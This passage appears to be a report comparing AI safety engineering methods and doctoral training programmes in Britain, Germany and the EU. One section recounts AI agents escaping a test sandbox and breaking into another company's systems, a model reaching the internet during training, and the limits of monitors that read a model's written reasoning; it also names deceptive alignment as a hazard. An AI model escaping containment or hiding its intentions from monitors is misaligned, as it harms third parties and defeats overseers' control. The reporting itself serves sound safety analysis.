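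The best reason to start with deployed systems is that people can observe the harm. A hospital that uses an AI dosing tool can count dosing errors, change the tool and count again, so it will eventually find out if its safety work isn't helping. Someone who hopes to cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4% will never be able to measure the change that way, and a field without such feedback can go wrong for decades before anyone notices.

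Engineers have also adapted their methods before, adding software to their analyses in the 1980s and autonomous systems more recently. Hazard analysis does not require the hazard to be small or the system to be honest. Feakins and colleagues work through an example for a frontier model in which the two hazardous events are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.

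Writing "deceptive alignment" in a hazard log doesn't tell anyone how to detect it. A method for organising evidence is limited by the evidence people can get, so the objection about deception seems stronger than the reply. The engineers have the better case for most other failures, including many in general-purpose systems, because somebody can see the failure and fix its cause.

### When agents left their test environments

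In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training because of a configuration mistake.

These incidents support people worried about advanced AI in one important way, because the agents did damage before release. A safety case about customer use would have come too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reported that existing evaluations had missed failures in a different OpenAI model, which staff were using for long tasks. The company paused access to that model.

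But the remedies would be familiar to safety engineers. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened its networks, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone and describes several layers of protection. The sepsis tool's doses had a separate limit for the same reason.

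OpenAI built new evaluations from the long-running model's failures, and says that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in real use. American government agencies similarly drew on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents for part of the ten voluntary practices they issued in October 2026 for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

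OpenAI later replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident, so this result may overstate how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

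The September incident was a fairer test. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. But the model had already reached the internet. Both results also come from OpenAI itself.

On balance, the incidents support the engineers' methods, since isolation, monitoring and investigation seem to work on these agents. They also support the critics' view that developers have to apply these methods during training, well before anyone decides whether to release a model.

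The incidents don't settle the argument about deception. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and the company accepts that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it doesn't. We also can't learn much about extinction from these incidents, because people were able to stop the agents, study the records and make changes.

### What frontier developers have borrowed

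Frontier AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have taken up safety cases since 2024. The institute made them a research agenda that year and has published sample arguments, including one that a model cannot help with certain cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

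Much of this work builds on a framework by Clymer and colleagues, which offers four kinds of argument. Take the claim that a model won't cause a disastrous cyberattack:

- Inability: the model isn't skilled enough to do it.
- Control: the model might be skilled enough, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it despite the safeguards, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
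- Deference: an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges that the model is safe.

A developer has to move from claims of inability towards deference to an adviser as its models improve. McDermid, Jia and Habli are doubtful about both. A claim of inability depends on how hard and how well the testers tried, and deference is especially vulnerable to common mode failures because the adviser may share the model's faults.

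OpenAI went further in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It did not say that this documentation must already be a full safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

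In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing describes how the process should work. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI would also publish what it learns from investigating serious incidents.

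The written dissent resembles the risk cases that the Ministry of Defence rejected, and York's own researchers have been inconsistent about them. In 2025 McDermid, Jia and Habli found it attractive to have a developer present a safety case and a separate team argue against it. In 2026 Habli, with Feakins and Morgan, criticised Clymer and colleagues for recommending much the same. The 2025 view seems better suited to a company with billions of dollars at stake in its next model, since somebody would then have the job of disagreeing.

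### What is still missing

Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier developers have adopted the name and notation of safety cases without enough of the engineering behind them. Developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but the comparison gives them no support if they leave out the methods those industries use.

The biggest omission, in their view, is how the model was developed. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on whether to deploy a finished model. A fuller safety argument could also cover how the developer changed training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, and whether managers should have approved a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to follow.

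OpenAI's guidelines, which appeared six months after this criticism, address part of it by requiring a safety argument during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI did describe safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public.

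Developers also lack an agreed level of acceptable risk. The hospitals with the sepsis tool could aim for fewer than 1 harmful recommendation per 1,000 patients, and then debate whether that was good enough. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which focuses mainly on the first version of Anthropic's framework, found that the framework set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. The paper also calls for ways to hold a company accountable if it wrongly rates a dangerous model as safe. Kasirzadeh has also argued that AI safety is about much more than existential risk, so someone can define the field broadly and still take catastrophes seriously.

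An independent judge is also missing. A nuclear regulator can reject a company's safety case, but only people who work for OpenAI can veto its training runs. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the safety argument, but on 9 October 2026 the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three researchers had warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, an employee who writes a dissent is in a weaker position than a regulator.

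Mandatory national rules in the United States were still a proposal that autumn, and OpenAI was pushing Congress to adopt them, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, but it would be the industry's own. Mowshowitz, who worries about losing control of AI, doesn't know whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if the company fully carried it out.

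York's students are learning several of the things that frontier developers lack, but they may find it hard to apply these to the most capable models without a frontier developer among the centre's partners.

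## What does training in a cohort consist of, and does it help?

Students in a centre for doctoral training spend part of their four years on courses, group work and events with the others in their intake. Many students and staff value this, but it is much less clear whether it produces better researchers, because hardly anyone has compared these students with similar students elsewhere.

### What UKRI requires

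In the 2023 competition, UKRI asked each centre to take at least ten students a year, have 20 to 40 supervisors, and provide taught courses with formal assessment. Group training had to continue throughout the PhD, and students had to learn from other intakes as well as their own.

UKRI also wanted every student to have opportunities beyond the thesis, such as working in a company or visiting a laboratory abroad. All students had to study responsible innovation, which means considering the ethics and social effects of research while planning it, and involving the people it might affect. Supervisors still had to design projects that students could finish and write up within four years.

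The King's and Imperial centre started under slightly looser rules. Centres in the earlier round had to offer four-year funding, cohort training and courses in responsible innovation, but could design the rest themselves, according to EPSRC's (2021) review of its own support for PhD students.

### Four years at York

York selects students partly for their ability to work with others. According to SAINTS CDT's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants for September 2025 went through three stages. They first gave their qualifications, and those who got through then wrote a statement of their research ideas. Finally, they supplied two references and spent a full day at a group selection event in March. The event may favour confident talkers, but it also lets York see whether applicants can listen to people from other disciplines.

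Applicants who receive an offer then work out their topics with a supervisor, taking into account the team they will join. Those with little or no programming experience can take a free week-long course before the PhD begins. York wants even its philosophers to know enough programming to examine claims about software accurately.

Students spend much of the first six months on courses and teamwork, and York assesses both group and individual work. They then gradually spend more of their time on research, some of it in a team and some on their own topic, while taking further courses.

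Students go on a "research exchange", a period of work in industry or the public sector. A law student might spend it at a regulator. York's partners also provide guest lectures, data and case studies.

The students work mainly at the university's Institute for Safe Autonomy, but can also use their own departments' facilities. They should have a thesis ready to submit by the end of their fourth year, which should be 2028 for full-time students in the first intake.

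### Training at King's and Imperial

At the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, students register at either King's College London or Imperial College London, depending on where their main supervisor works, and can take relevant courses at both. The technical courses cover AI that uses explicit models. Other courses cover the philosophy and ethics of AI, starting a business, and explaining research to the public. King's told early applicants that they would gain technical skills and a deep understanding of AI's ethical, social and legal implications.

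Companies take part in much of the training. They help to run a group project and to write the challenges for a hackathon, an event where teams try to build something in a short time. A delivery company might ask for a robot that can explain why it took a longer route.

The students also go on a retreat every year, share laboratory space and have their own support networks. Some gain experience by helping to organise the centre's conference on safe and trusted AI. Partners offer internships, which seem to be optional.

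The centres differ most in how they bring in other subjects. King's and Imperial do this mostly by teaching ethics and law to students who work on technical problems, whereas York also recruits lawyers, philosophers and sociologists as students.

### When lawyers and programmers start together

A cohort should let students learn from people in other subjects and save them from working alone for four years. Its members may also stay in touch afterwards. That could be useful in AI safety, where some may become regulators and others the engineers they regulate.

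A hypothetical exercise illustrates what York's mix of disciplines might add. A computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher study the sepsis tool together. The computer scientist finds that doctors accept 98% of its recommendations and takes this as a sign that it works well. The lawyer asks whether a doctor who accepts almost everything is still exercising judgement, which could matter in court. The philosopher doubts that it is fair to blame a doctor who has 20 seconds to decide.

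They realise that the 98% could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The computer scientist then designs a test on simulated patients that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations, and counts how many of those the doctors reject. None of the three would necessarily have thought of this test alone, and the result would go into the safety case.

York recruits each intake of about 12 students from seven main subjects, including mathematics and health sciences. It sets no quota for each subject, so an intake may include only one philosopher. Perhaps nobody else in that year could spot a weak argument about moral responsibility, which is probably why access to the student's home department matters.

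Broad training can also make students' research less deep. In *Eyes front in the 'top-down' centres* (Howgego and Jump, 2012), Alison Rodger, who directed a molecular biology centre at the University of Warwick, admitted that her students' multidisciplinary projects would "never have the depth" of ordinary ones, but she was still "fanatically in favour" of the centres. That trade-off seems reasonable for work on safety cases, where an engineer's test may depend on an assumption about how doctors behave.

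### What the first 16 centres told UKRI

UKRI invited representatives of all 16 AI centres from the first round to a meeting on 14 July 2022, when the centres had been training students for almost three years. UKRI (2022) summarised what attendees said about running a cohort.

They thought it important to bring students together early, for example at a retreat or in a journal club to discuss recent papers. More team-building led students to collaborate and start their own multidisciplinary projects. Having two supervisors from different subjects also worked, as long as both were actively involved. But some warned against multidisciplinary research "for the sake of it", because students could lose core skills in AI.

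Several of the problems came from the taught part of the PhD. Some centres used a "1 + 3" model, with a year of mostly taught training before three years of research. Some students on this model kept thinking like master's students and saw the first year as a top-up to their education. A few centres responded by cutting lectures and instead assessing research activities such as the journal club. York's six months of courses and teamwork may avoid some of these problems, though its students still face assessments.

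Later on, students concentrated on publishing papers and lost enthusiasm for training, especially in "soft" skills such as communication. That is understandable, since a student who wants an academic job will probably gain more from a good paper than from another workshop.

After the pandemic, some students wanted to work from home or lived far from their centre, which made it hard to build group spirit. Supervisors often didn't know about the cohort training or didn't believe in it, so the representatives discussed giving them an induction as well.

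The centres also had trouble keeping managers. The job is demanding but offers little career progression, and when a manager leaves, much of the knowledge of how to run the centre goes too.

Companies were also a source of frustration because some didn't keep commitments they had made at the start, and the centres couldn't enforce them. Placements were particularly hard to arrange because of disputes over intellectual property and because students didn't want to interrupt their research. International students could also run into visa problems, and UKRI's rules about stipends during internships were unclear.

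These reports come from people who ran the centres and might soon want more money from UKRI, so their complaints are more convincing than their praise. The complaints suggest that a cohort needs continual work from supervisors, managers and companies, who all have other commitments.

### Do students in centres do better?

The closest thing to a fair test comes from neuroscience in the 1990s, when the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, funded four-year PhDs at UCL similar to those at today's centres. It later compared students who had accepted places with those who had turned down an offer for an ordinary three-year PhD. According to Howgego and Jump, the four-year students had produced twice as many papers nine years after starting, whether the others had studied at UCL or elsewhere.

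This is a much better comparison than most because both groups were good enough to get an offer. But the students chose which group to join, and those who accepted may already have been keener on research careers. They also had an extra year of funding, which might have helped them publish more even without a cohort. Howgego and Jump don't say how many students took part. We also can't learn much about AI safety training in the 2020s from one university's neuroscience programme in the 1990s.

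The charity Wellcome has found that students in its cohort programmes are more likely to stay in research than the average British PhD graduate in biomedicine. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence, because places on these programmes are competitive and their students might have stayed in research at a higher rate anyway.

EPSRC has information about far more students, around 11,000 at any one time. About 45% are in centres for doctoral training and another 45% have studentships from broad grants to universities. Most of the rest work on projects that companies arrange.

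About 75% of EPSRC's students submit a thesis. Students in centres and on company projects are slightly less likely to submit one than students on the broad grants. EPSRC has only anecdotal evidence that this is because companies hire some students before they finish. If so, the lower submission rate in centres could partly reflect successful training.

Among students who started between 2010 and 2014, the average time to submit a thesis fell in centres but stayed fairly stable on the other two routes. EPSRC takes this as a sign of better project design and management. The fall doesn't show that cohorts help students finish, because students on the three routes may have differed from the start.

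EPSRC assessed satisfaction partly through focus groups. Students wanted more activities with other students, at their own university and elsewhere. They were happier when they could choose their training, while those with a fixed list of requirements found it restrictive and felt it kept them from more useful things. This creates a difficulty for centres, because a group can train together only if its members do some of the same training.

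Two theses by people who have worked in doctoral education looked more closely at what students value. McGee (2023), in *Support, belonging and access*, surveyed 209 students and interviewed 11 members of staff. She found that centres had benefits, including peer support, and thought universities without such large grants could reproduce some of them. She openly discusses having managed and taught students in a centre.

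*Understanding the contributions of UKRI-funded cohort-based doctoral training models* (Kneafsey, 2024) is based on a sample of nine students at the University of Glasgow. They were funded by Scottish graduate schools for the arts and social sciences, which support students at many universities. The students valued the training, but daily contact with peers, colleagues and supervisors had helped them most. Kneafsey concluded that people had simply assumed the schools were valuable. The sample is very small, and a centre with its own shared offices might do better because it can provide some of that daily contact.

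Official assessments of centres haven't settled whether cohort training helps either. An independent review in 2012 found that most of EPSRC's centres were making good progress or better. But a later review gave only 44 of 115 centres the top rating of "good", and 19 had to attend further interviews because they fell short of "satisfactory", according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (2018). EPSRC's chief executive had described the programme as the "gold standard" for cohort-based training, and the individual ratings came out only after a freedom of information request. The ratings show that quality varied a lot between centres, but not how the average centre compares with an ordinary PhD.

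There doesn't seem to be a controlled comparison for the AI centres. *EPSRC review of doctoral education* (Stevenson, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) covered 114 studies of doctoral education in engineering and the physical sciences, and found a lack of research that compared groups or followed students over time. The studies described different approaches to training but didn't measure their effects on students' results.

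Rodger had already been unable to identify a suitable control group in 2012, because centres may attract better applicants and too few people turn down a place for the Wellcome Trust's method to work. At the time, EPSRC had no plans to record what centre students published or where they went to work.

York alone is too small to answer the question. Suppose researchers compared its 60 students with 60 similar students elsewhere, and 75% of the comparison group submitted a thesis. The margin of error on the difference would be roughly:

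1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 60) = 0.155

York's rate would therefore have to be about 15 percentage points higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 600 students in each group, about the minimum the 12 newer centres should train, the difference needed falls to about five points. UKRI could attempt such a study by following applicants who narrowly missed a place and did a PhD elsewhere, although they might be slightly weaker on average.

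### What the training costs

Tony Barrett, a chemist at Imperial, called the time that students in the early centres spent on soft skills "an appalling waste" of their talent. He also thought the centres would devalue the PhD by weakening its requirement for original research.

Training at York seems to take only a little time away from research. Even if courses and teamwork took up all of the first six months, students would still have 42 months for research. EPSRC's broad grants fund students for just over 42 months on average, and those students also spend some of that time on training. So York's extra months of funding roughly cover the time spent on its extra teaching, although later courses and exchanges take time too.

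A longer PhD costs more, so the same budget supports fewer students. Adrian Sutton, who chaired a centre at Imperial, estimated that this kind of training cost 60% more than a traditional PhD. When EPSRC moved money from individual projects to help pay for centres, it expected to support 1,000 fewer students in 2011–12 than in the year before.

The gap may since have narrowed. By 2021 EPSRC was spending roughly the same per student on centres as on its broad grants. But this comparison leaves out anything that universities and companies add, and students on the broad grants had also begun to receive longer funding. EPSRC concluded that it should put excellent training and opportunities ahead of student numbers. That choice is defensible, but it needs better evidence that the training makes a difference.

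### A few universities and a second tier

Centres also concentrate students in a few places. EPSRC's second generation of centres, from 2013, consisted of 115 centres at 40 universities, according to Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*. But EPSRC's broad grants usually go to just over 40 universities as well, so abolishing the centres wouldn't necessarily spread the money much further. The problem is greater in a narrow subject like AI safety, because anyone who wants to join a publicly funded cohort that studies only that subject has to move to York. That may be impossible for someone with a family or a partner who works elsewhere.

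Students at the same university but outside the centre may feel like second-class citizens. At the July 2022 meeting, somebody asked how to manage the "very different experiences" of the two groups. In 2020, a student on a UKRI-funded programme raised similar concerns about fairness with the UK Council for Graduate Education, according to its *PhD Cohort Programmes*. In the social sciences, students without research council funding did not always know what they were missing, according to *The DTC Effect*.

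Sutton replied that good practice in centres spreads to everyone else. Rodger was less sure, because getting Warwick to adopt her centre's methods had taken a great deal of personal effort. UKRI now requires centres to let students with other funding benefit from the training. This should help, but students who attend the seminars without a place on the retreat or a desk in the shared office will still notice that they get less than the centre's own students.

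### Who decides what students study?

Teams have to describe their subject years before the last students arrive. York's last intake will start in 2028, five years after the team wrote its full proposal, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Four months before ChatGPT came out, the 16 centres discussed the skills Britain would need over the next five to 15 years. UKRI's summary of the discussion mentioned energy-efficient AI and quantum AI but not large language models.

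The proposal fixes only the theme, however, so students who start in 2028 can still choose problems that nobody knew about in 2023. The King's and Imperial centre also adapted. It was known for symbolic AI, but many of its students ended up working on neural networks. Replacing 20 or more supervisors is much harder than changing a topic, so students' choices will still depend on what the supervisors knew about in 2023.

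Another worry is that companies will steer students towards their own problems. Partners helped to design the training at both main centres, and EPSRC expects companies to take part in running centres. A partner that might later employ the students has some influence even if it gives no instructions, because few people want to embarrass a future employer.

Each centre has an independent advisory board, however, and when the centres complained to UKRI, their funder, in July 2022, it was that some companies did too little. This is some evidence that companies did not interfere, but the centres depended on them for money and placements, and so had a reason not to report interference to UKRI. EPSRC's focus groups found a subtler problem, in which students with an academic and an industrial supervisor struggled to satisfy both.

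### A student with a fellowship

A student with an earmarked fellowship avoids most of these constraints. The Future of Life Institute's fellows, for example, can choose their university, so they can look for the supervisor who best suits their idea. Their research doesn't have to fit a bid that somebody else wrote years earlier, and they don't have to take a programme of courses designed for 12 people. But it does have to fall within the institute's definition of existential safety, which limits their choice of subject.

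Fellows give up the ready-made group. The Oxford Big Data Institute tells applicants that those who start a PhD outside a centre won't necessarily start alongside other students. A fellow usually still has colleagues in the supervisor's research group, and Kneafsey's interviews suggest that this kind of daily contact helps most. But if the group works on something else, the fellow may have no colleagues nearby who think about extinction.

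The Future of Life Institute's events partly make up for this. A student can meet people from around the world who work on the same unusual problem, which York's mixed cohort may not offer. But the other fellows go home afterwards, so the student can't regularly show them a failed proof over lunch. A confident student with a clear idea and a good research group might prefer the fellowship, while someone changing subject, such as a lawyer who has never programmed, would probably do better at York.

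York says it is happy to discuss places with students who have other funding, although they have to go through the same selection and the costs are higher than for an ordinary PhD. A fellow whose funder agreed to cover the extra cost might be able to bring a topic and money to York and still start alongside 11 other students.

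## What do comparable European programmes do?

Most public programmes in continental Europe train students to make AI dependable enough for companies, hospitals and governments to use. Germany has a national graduate school for this in Munich, and the EU funds doctoral networks. Both usually employ doctoral candidates for three years, whereas British centres fund students for four. Neither Germany nor the EU reserves places in these programmes for research on how people could lose control of AI.

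### Munich's school in reliable AI

The Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI) belongs to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU). It is one of the three Zuse Schools that the federal research ministry funds through DAAD.

DAAD (2021) invited bids for schools in AI generally, mainly to attract talented people to Germany and keep them there. Eighteen groups expressed an interest, six wrote full proposals and three won, according to Kooperation international's *More international AI specialists for Germany*. Germany therefore got a school in reliable AI much as Britain got a centre at York, because a team of academics proposed one and beat its rivals.

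The other two winners chose different subjects. ELIZA, led by the Technical University of Darmstadt, covers machine learning. SECAI, in Dresden and Leipzig, combines kinds of AI that researchers used to develop separately, and builds AI into chips and medical devices, according to DAAD's *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*. Its methods resemble the hybrid systems King's and Imperial wanted to teach, but it seems to focus more on new methods and hardware than on safety guarantees.

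The Munich team justifies its subject partly on economic grounds. According to TUM's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in reliable AI*, industry and society make less use of AI because it is unreliable. Stephan Günnemann, the school's spokesperson, says in DAAD's *Zuse School relAI* that people won't want to use AI in society unless it is secure and reliable.

On this view, good safety research leads to wider use of AI. Someone worried about human extinction might want the same research to show when a developer should stop. A school that wants companies to adopt AI will probably study problems that companies already have.

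### What relAI means by reliable

The school divides reliability into four themes, which DAAD defines briefly. A hospital tool that looks for tumours in scans can illustrate all four:

- Safety means designing AI so that it causes no harm or danger. The tool shouldn't start missing tumours because the hospital has bought a new scanner.
- Security means withstanding attacks and information leaks. Nobody should be able to hide a tumour from the tool by changing a few pixels.
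- Privacy means protecting data and keeping it confidential. Nobody should be able to work out from the finished tool whose scans the developers used.
- Responsibility means building social norms and ethical principles into AI. The tool shouldn't work well for men and badly for women.

York would examine most of these problems under safety, because each could harm a patient, whereas relAI treats safety as only one part of the subject.

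The themes can conflict, which is a good reason to teach them together. One standard way to protect privacy is to add random noise to a result to hide whether a particular person's record contributed to it. Under the usual definition, differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

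If a hospital publishes a patient count with this much privacy, the noise usually added has a standard deviation of √2 / 0.1, or about 14. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 4,000 patients, but it is more than a third of a count of 40. Protecting everyone's privacy equally can therefore give the least accurate results for the smallest groups. This is a problem for responsibility, and for safety if doctors rely on the results.

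Students work on these themes through mathematics and algorithms, and through applications in medicine, robotics and algorithmic decision-making. The research topics TUM lists include risk-aware optimisation, which considers how bad the worst outcomes are as well as the average.

For example, a warehouse robot might have two ways of driving. The fast way costs nothing on most trips but causes €1,000 of damage on one trip in 1,000, an average of €1 per trip. The slow way wastes €2 of time on every trip. The fast way is cheaper on average, but in the worst 1% of trips it costs an average of €100, while the slow way still costs €2. An engineer who cares about those trips would make the robot drive slowly.

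The same reasoning could apply to a catastrophe only if the engineer knew how often it happens, and no records can show that for human extinction.

### From a master's degree to a salaried post

Master's students at the Zuse Schools receive up to €992 a month for up to two years, according to DAAD's *Context and programme objectives*. Those who do excellent work can then move into a paid doctoral post for up to three years, on a standard public-sector pay grade with social benefits. Students pay no tuition fees at either level, and the schools can give extra help to those with partners or children.

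Germany is more generous to foreign students than Britain is. Britain's TechExpert scheme pays its extra stipends only to students who qualify for home fees, while Germany's Zuse Schools recruit worldwide. Nil Ayday, for example, came from Turkey to relAI as a master's student and stayed for her doctorate, as Lüber reports in *Deep tech needs deep thinking* (2026).

This route also gives supervisors up to two years to find out whether a student is good at research, whereas York has to decide after written applications, references and a day of group exercises. But relAI also takes doctoral candidates from elsewhere. In its latest round, it asked for applications by 13 January 2026, planned interviews for February and offered posts from April.

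Doctoral candidates at relAI have a team of supervisors that includes the school's academic fellows and outside partners. Günnemann says the team combines experts in methods with experts in an application. A student working on the tumour tool might therefore have both a mathematician and somebody who knows medical imaging. The school has 33 fellows. Doctoral candidates can also mentor its master's students.

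The training also includes internships, stays abroad, and courses in soft skills and science communication. Lectures and seminars are optional for doctoral candidates, but those who want the school's certificate must earn credits in courses related to their subject, according to DAAD's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable Artificial Intelligence*. This seems to give candidates more choice than York's first six months of courses and teamwork. Candidates can also start at any time of year, which may make them less of a cohort.

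DAAD lists Allianz, BMW, Bosch, Siemens and Google among relAI's industrial partners. Like York's partners, most of them use AI or build it into other products, but Google also develops some of the most capable models. That could give relAI's students a connection that York's students lack, although the list doesn't show how much access they get.

Students funded from another source can become associated candidates if their research is relevant and one of their supervisors is a relAI fellow. They follow the same curriculum and receive travel grants. They resemble the aligned students at King's.

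### How many students, and for how long?

In July 2023, relAI had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, according to TUM (2023). It could offer 15 master's places and ten doctoral posts a year, slightly fewer doctoral places than York's 12. If it has filled every doctoral post since then, about 50 candidates would have started by summer 2026, but only the first 20 or so would have reached the end of a three-year contract.

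It is less clear how long the school will last. If the three schools share the ministry's €24 million equally, each will get €8 million. At the maximum of €3 million a year, that would last two years and eight months. TUM's funding began in July 2022, so its share would have run out in early 2025.

Yet relAI was still recruiting in 2026. DAAD's *Zuse Schools fördern KI-Toptalente* ("Zuse Schools support top AI talent", 2022) described the €24 million as an initial sum. Either the ministry has added more or the schools have spent well below the maximum. DAAD announced no end date, but a three-year contract starting in April 2026 would run until 2029, so the school presumably has money for its current candidates until then.

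British centres give applicants more certainty because UKRI commits to five intakes and enough time for them to finish. The German arrangement may be easier to extend, since the ministry can add to an existing school without making it compete against 31 other bids.

According to DAAD, relAI's students have won three best paper awards and a runner-up award at leading machine learning conferences. This is some evidence that they do good research, but the awards are for new and important results in machine learning, which may or may not make a hospital or a robot safer.

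### How an EU doctoral network works

The European Commission holds a competition for doctoral networks every year, and each consortium can choose any subject. The Commission therefore doesn't decide in advance how many networks will work on AI safety, and in some years there may be none.

At least three organisations must recruit candidates, according to the European Commission's *Guide for Applicants* (2026). They must be in three different countries that belong to the EU or are associated with its research programme, and at least one must be in the EU. Other organisations anywhere in the world can join as associated partners, which train candidates or host them temporarily but do not employ them.

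A standard network can support up to 540 months of employment in total, enough for 15 candidates for three years each. There are two variants. In an industrial doctorate, candidates spend at least half their time outside academia. In a joint doctorate, universities award a joint degree or several degrees, and candidates' contracts can last up to four years.

Candidates in standard networks can now spend up to half their contract at other organisations. The limit was a third until the Commission raised it for the 2026 call. A candidate on a three-year contract could spend 18 months with a carmaker, a hospital or a regulator. A network could also make an American AI company an associated partner and send candidates there.

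The rule that candidates must come from another country doesn't apply to refugees, and time spent on holidays or compulsory national service doesn't count. But under it, most networks still can't train a master's student and then employ the same person for a doctorate, as relAI does. Nil Ayday, for example, could not normally have moved from her master's degree in Munich to a network's post in Germany.

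Each bid goes to one of eight panels, such as engineering, life sciences or social sciences. From 2026, the first subject keyword that applicants choose decides the panel. This could be awkward for a network that combines engineers, lawyers and sociologists, as York's centre does, because an engineering panel might be unfamiliar with the law and a social science panel might struggle to judge a method for verifying neural networks.

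Evaluators score each proposal on three criteria, and a proposal that scores below 3 out of 5 on any of them fails. If a proposal scored below 80% in 2025, the team may not submit a similar one in 2026. Evaluators check whether the two are similar whenever at least 70% of the recruiting organisations are the same.

The rule saves evaluators from repeatedly reading weak proposals, but it could be hard on a small field, where the same few groups would make up almost any consortium. A team barred from applying in 2026 could still apply in 2027, whereas British teams that were unsuccessful in 2019 had to wait until 2023 for another competition in AI.

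### What one network costs

The EU pays a fixed amount for each month that a network employs a candidate. The rates below are for the 2026 call and come from *MSCA Doctoral Networks* (2026) by Ricketts, a project officer at the EU's research agency. The last column shows the cost of the largest possible network, with 15 candidates for 36 months.

| | Per candidate per month | 15 candidates for 36 months |
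|---|---|---|
| Living allowance | €4,250 | €2,295,000 |
| Mobility allowance | €710 | €383,400 |
| Research, training and networking | €1,600 | €864,000 |
| Management and indirect costs | €1,200 | €648,000 |
| Total without family allowances | €7,760 | €4,190,400 |
| Family allowance, if all 15 qualify | €660 | €356,400 |
| Total with family allowances | €8,420 | €4,546,800 |

A full network therefore costs between about €4.2 million and €4.5 million, before the EU adjusts the living allowance for each country's cost of living. This fits the call's total budget, which is €593 million for more than 130 networks and around 1,950 candidates, according to Scuola Normale Superiore's *Horizon Europe*. That is at most about €4.6 million per network.

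Each EU-funded candidate without a family allowance costs €279,360 over three years. This is roughly twice the £108,000 cost of a four-year British studentship, but the British figure excludes research expenses, while more than a third of the EU money goes to employers for research, training and administration.

The remaining €4,960 a month also has to cover tax and both the employer's and the employee's social insurance, according to NKS MSC (2026), Germany's advice office for the scheme. If the employer's contributions added 20% to the salary, for example, a candidate would earn about €4,130 a month before their own tax and insurance.

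No more than 40% of the EU's contribution can go to employers in one country. This limit applies to money rather than the number of candidates, so placing six of 15 candidates (40%) in one country can exceed it if that country is expensive.

Suppose the EU raises the living allowance there by 20% and leaves it unchanged in the other countries. Ignoring family allowances, each of the six candidates costs €8,610 a month, and each of the other nine costs €7,760. The six then account for:

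(6 × 8,610) / (6 × 8,610 + 9 × 7,760) = 42.5%

A bid that gives one country more than the permitted share of a network's funding is ineligible, however good its science. To qualify, the consortium would have to move a post abroad or shorten some contracts. The rule keeps rich countries from taking most of the money, but it also means that the best group in a small field can't train more than about a third of a network's candidates if it works in an expensive city.

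A standard network lasts at most 48 months, so candidates must start within the first 12 to get a full three-year contract. Someone who starts in month 15 can have only 33 months. A thesis that takes four years needs other funding at the end.

A network also has just one group of candidates. A consortium would have to win funding for at least four full networks to train as many students as York plans. Networks are good at bringing together people scattered around Europe, but a centre or graduate school is more likely to keep a subject going.

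### Extra money for AI in science

In 2026 the EU added €30 million, through a pilot called RAISE, for networks that apply AI to scientific research or develop new AI tools and methods. The pilot's stated purpose is to train researchers in every discipline to use AI-based scientific methods.

Consortia apply through the ordinary competition and explain in one part of the form why their network fits. Evaluators then rank the best proposals on the reserve list, with a combined cost of up to about three times the budget, by original score and relevance. A full network costs €4.2 million to €4.5 million, so €30 million would pay for about seven networks, or around 100 candidates.

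CORDIS's *MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026*, the EU's summary of the call, describes RAISE as support for networks whose main focus is using AI in science. A network that developed a new way to verify AI systems for laboratories might qualify, but a proposal about AI systems that deceive their operators would be harder to fit in. UKRI made a similar choice in 2025, when its focal awards in AI and data were for the biosciences.

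### Networks and national programmes on trust
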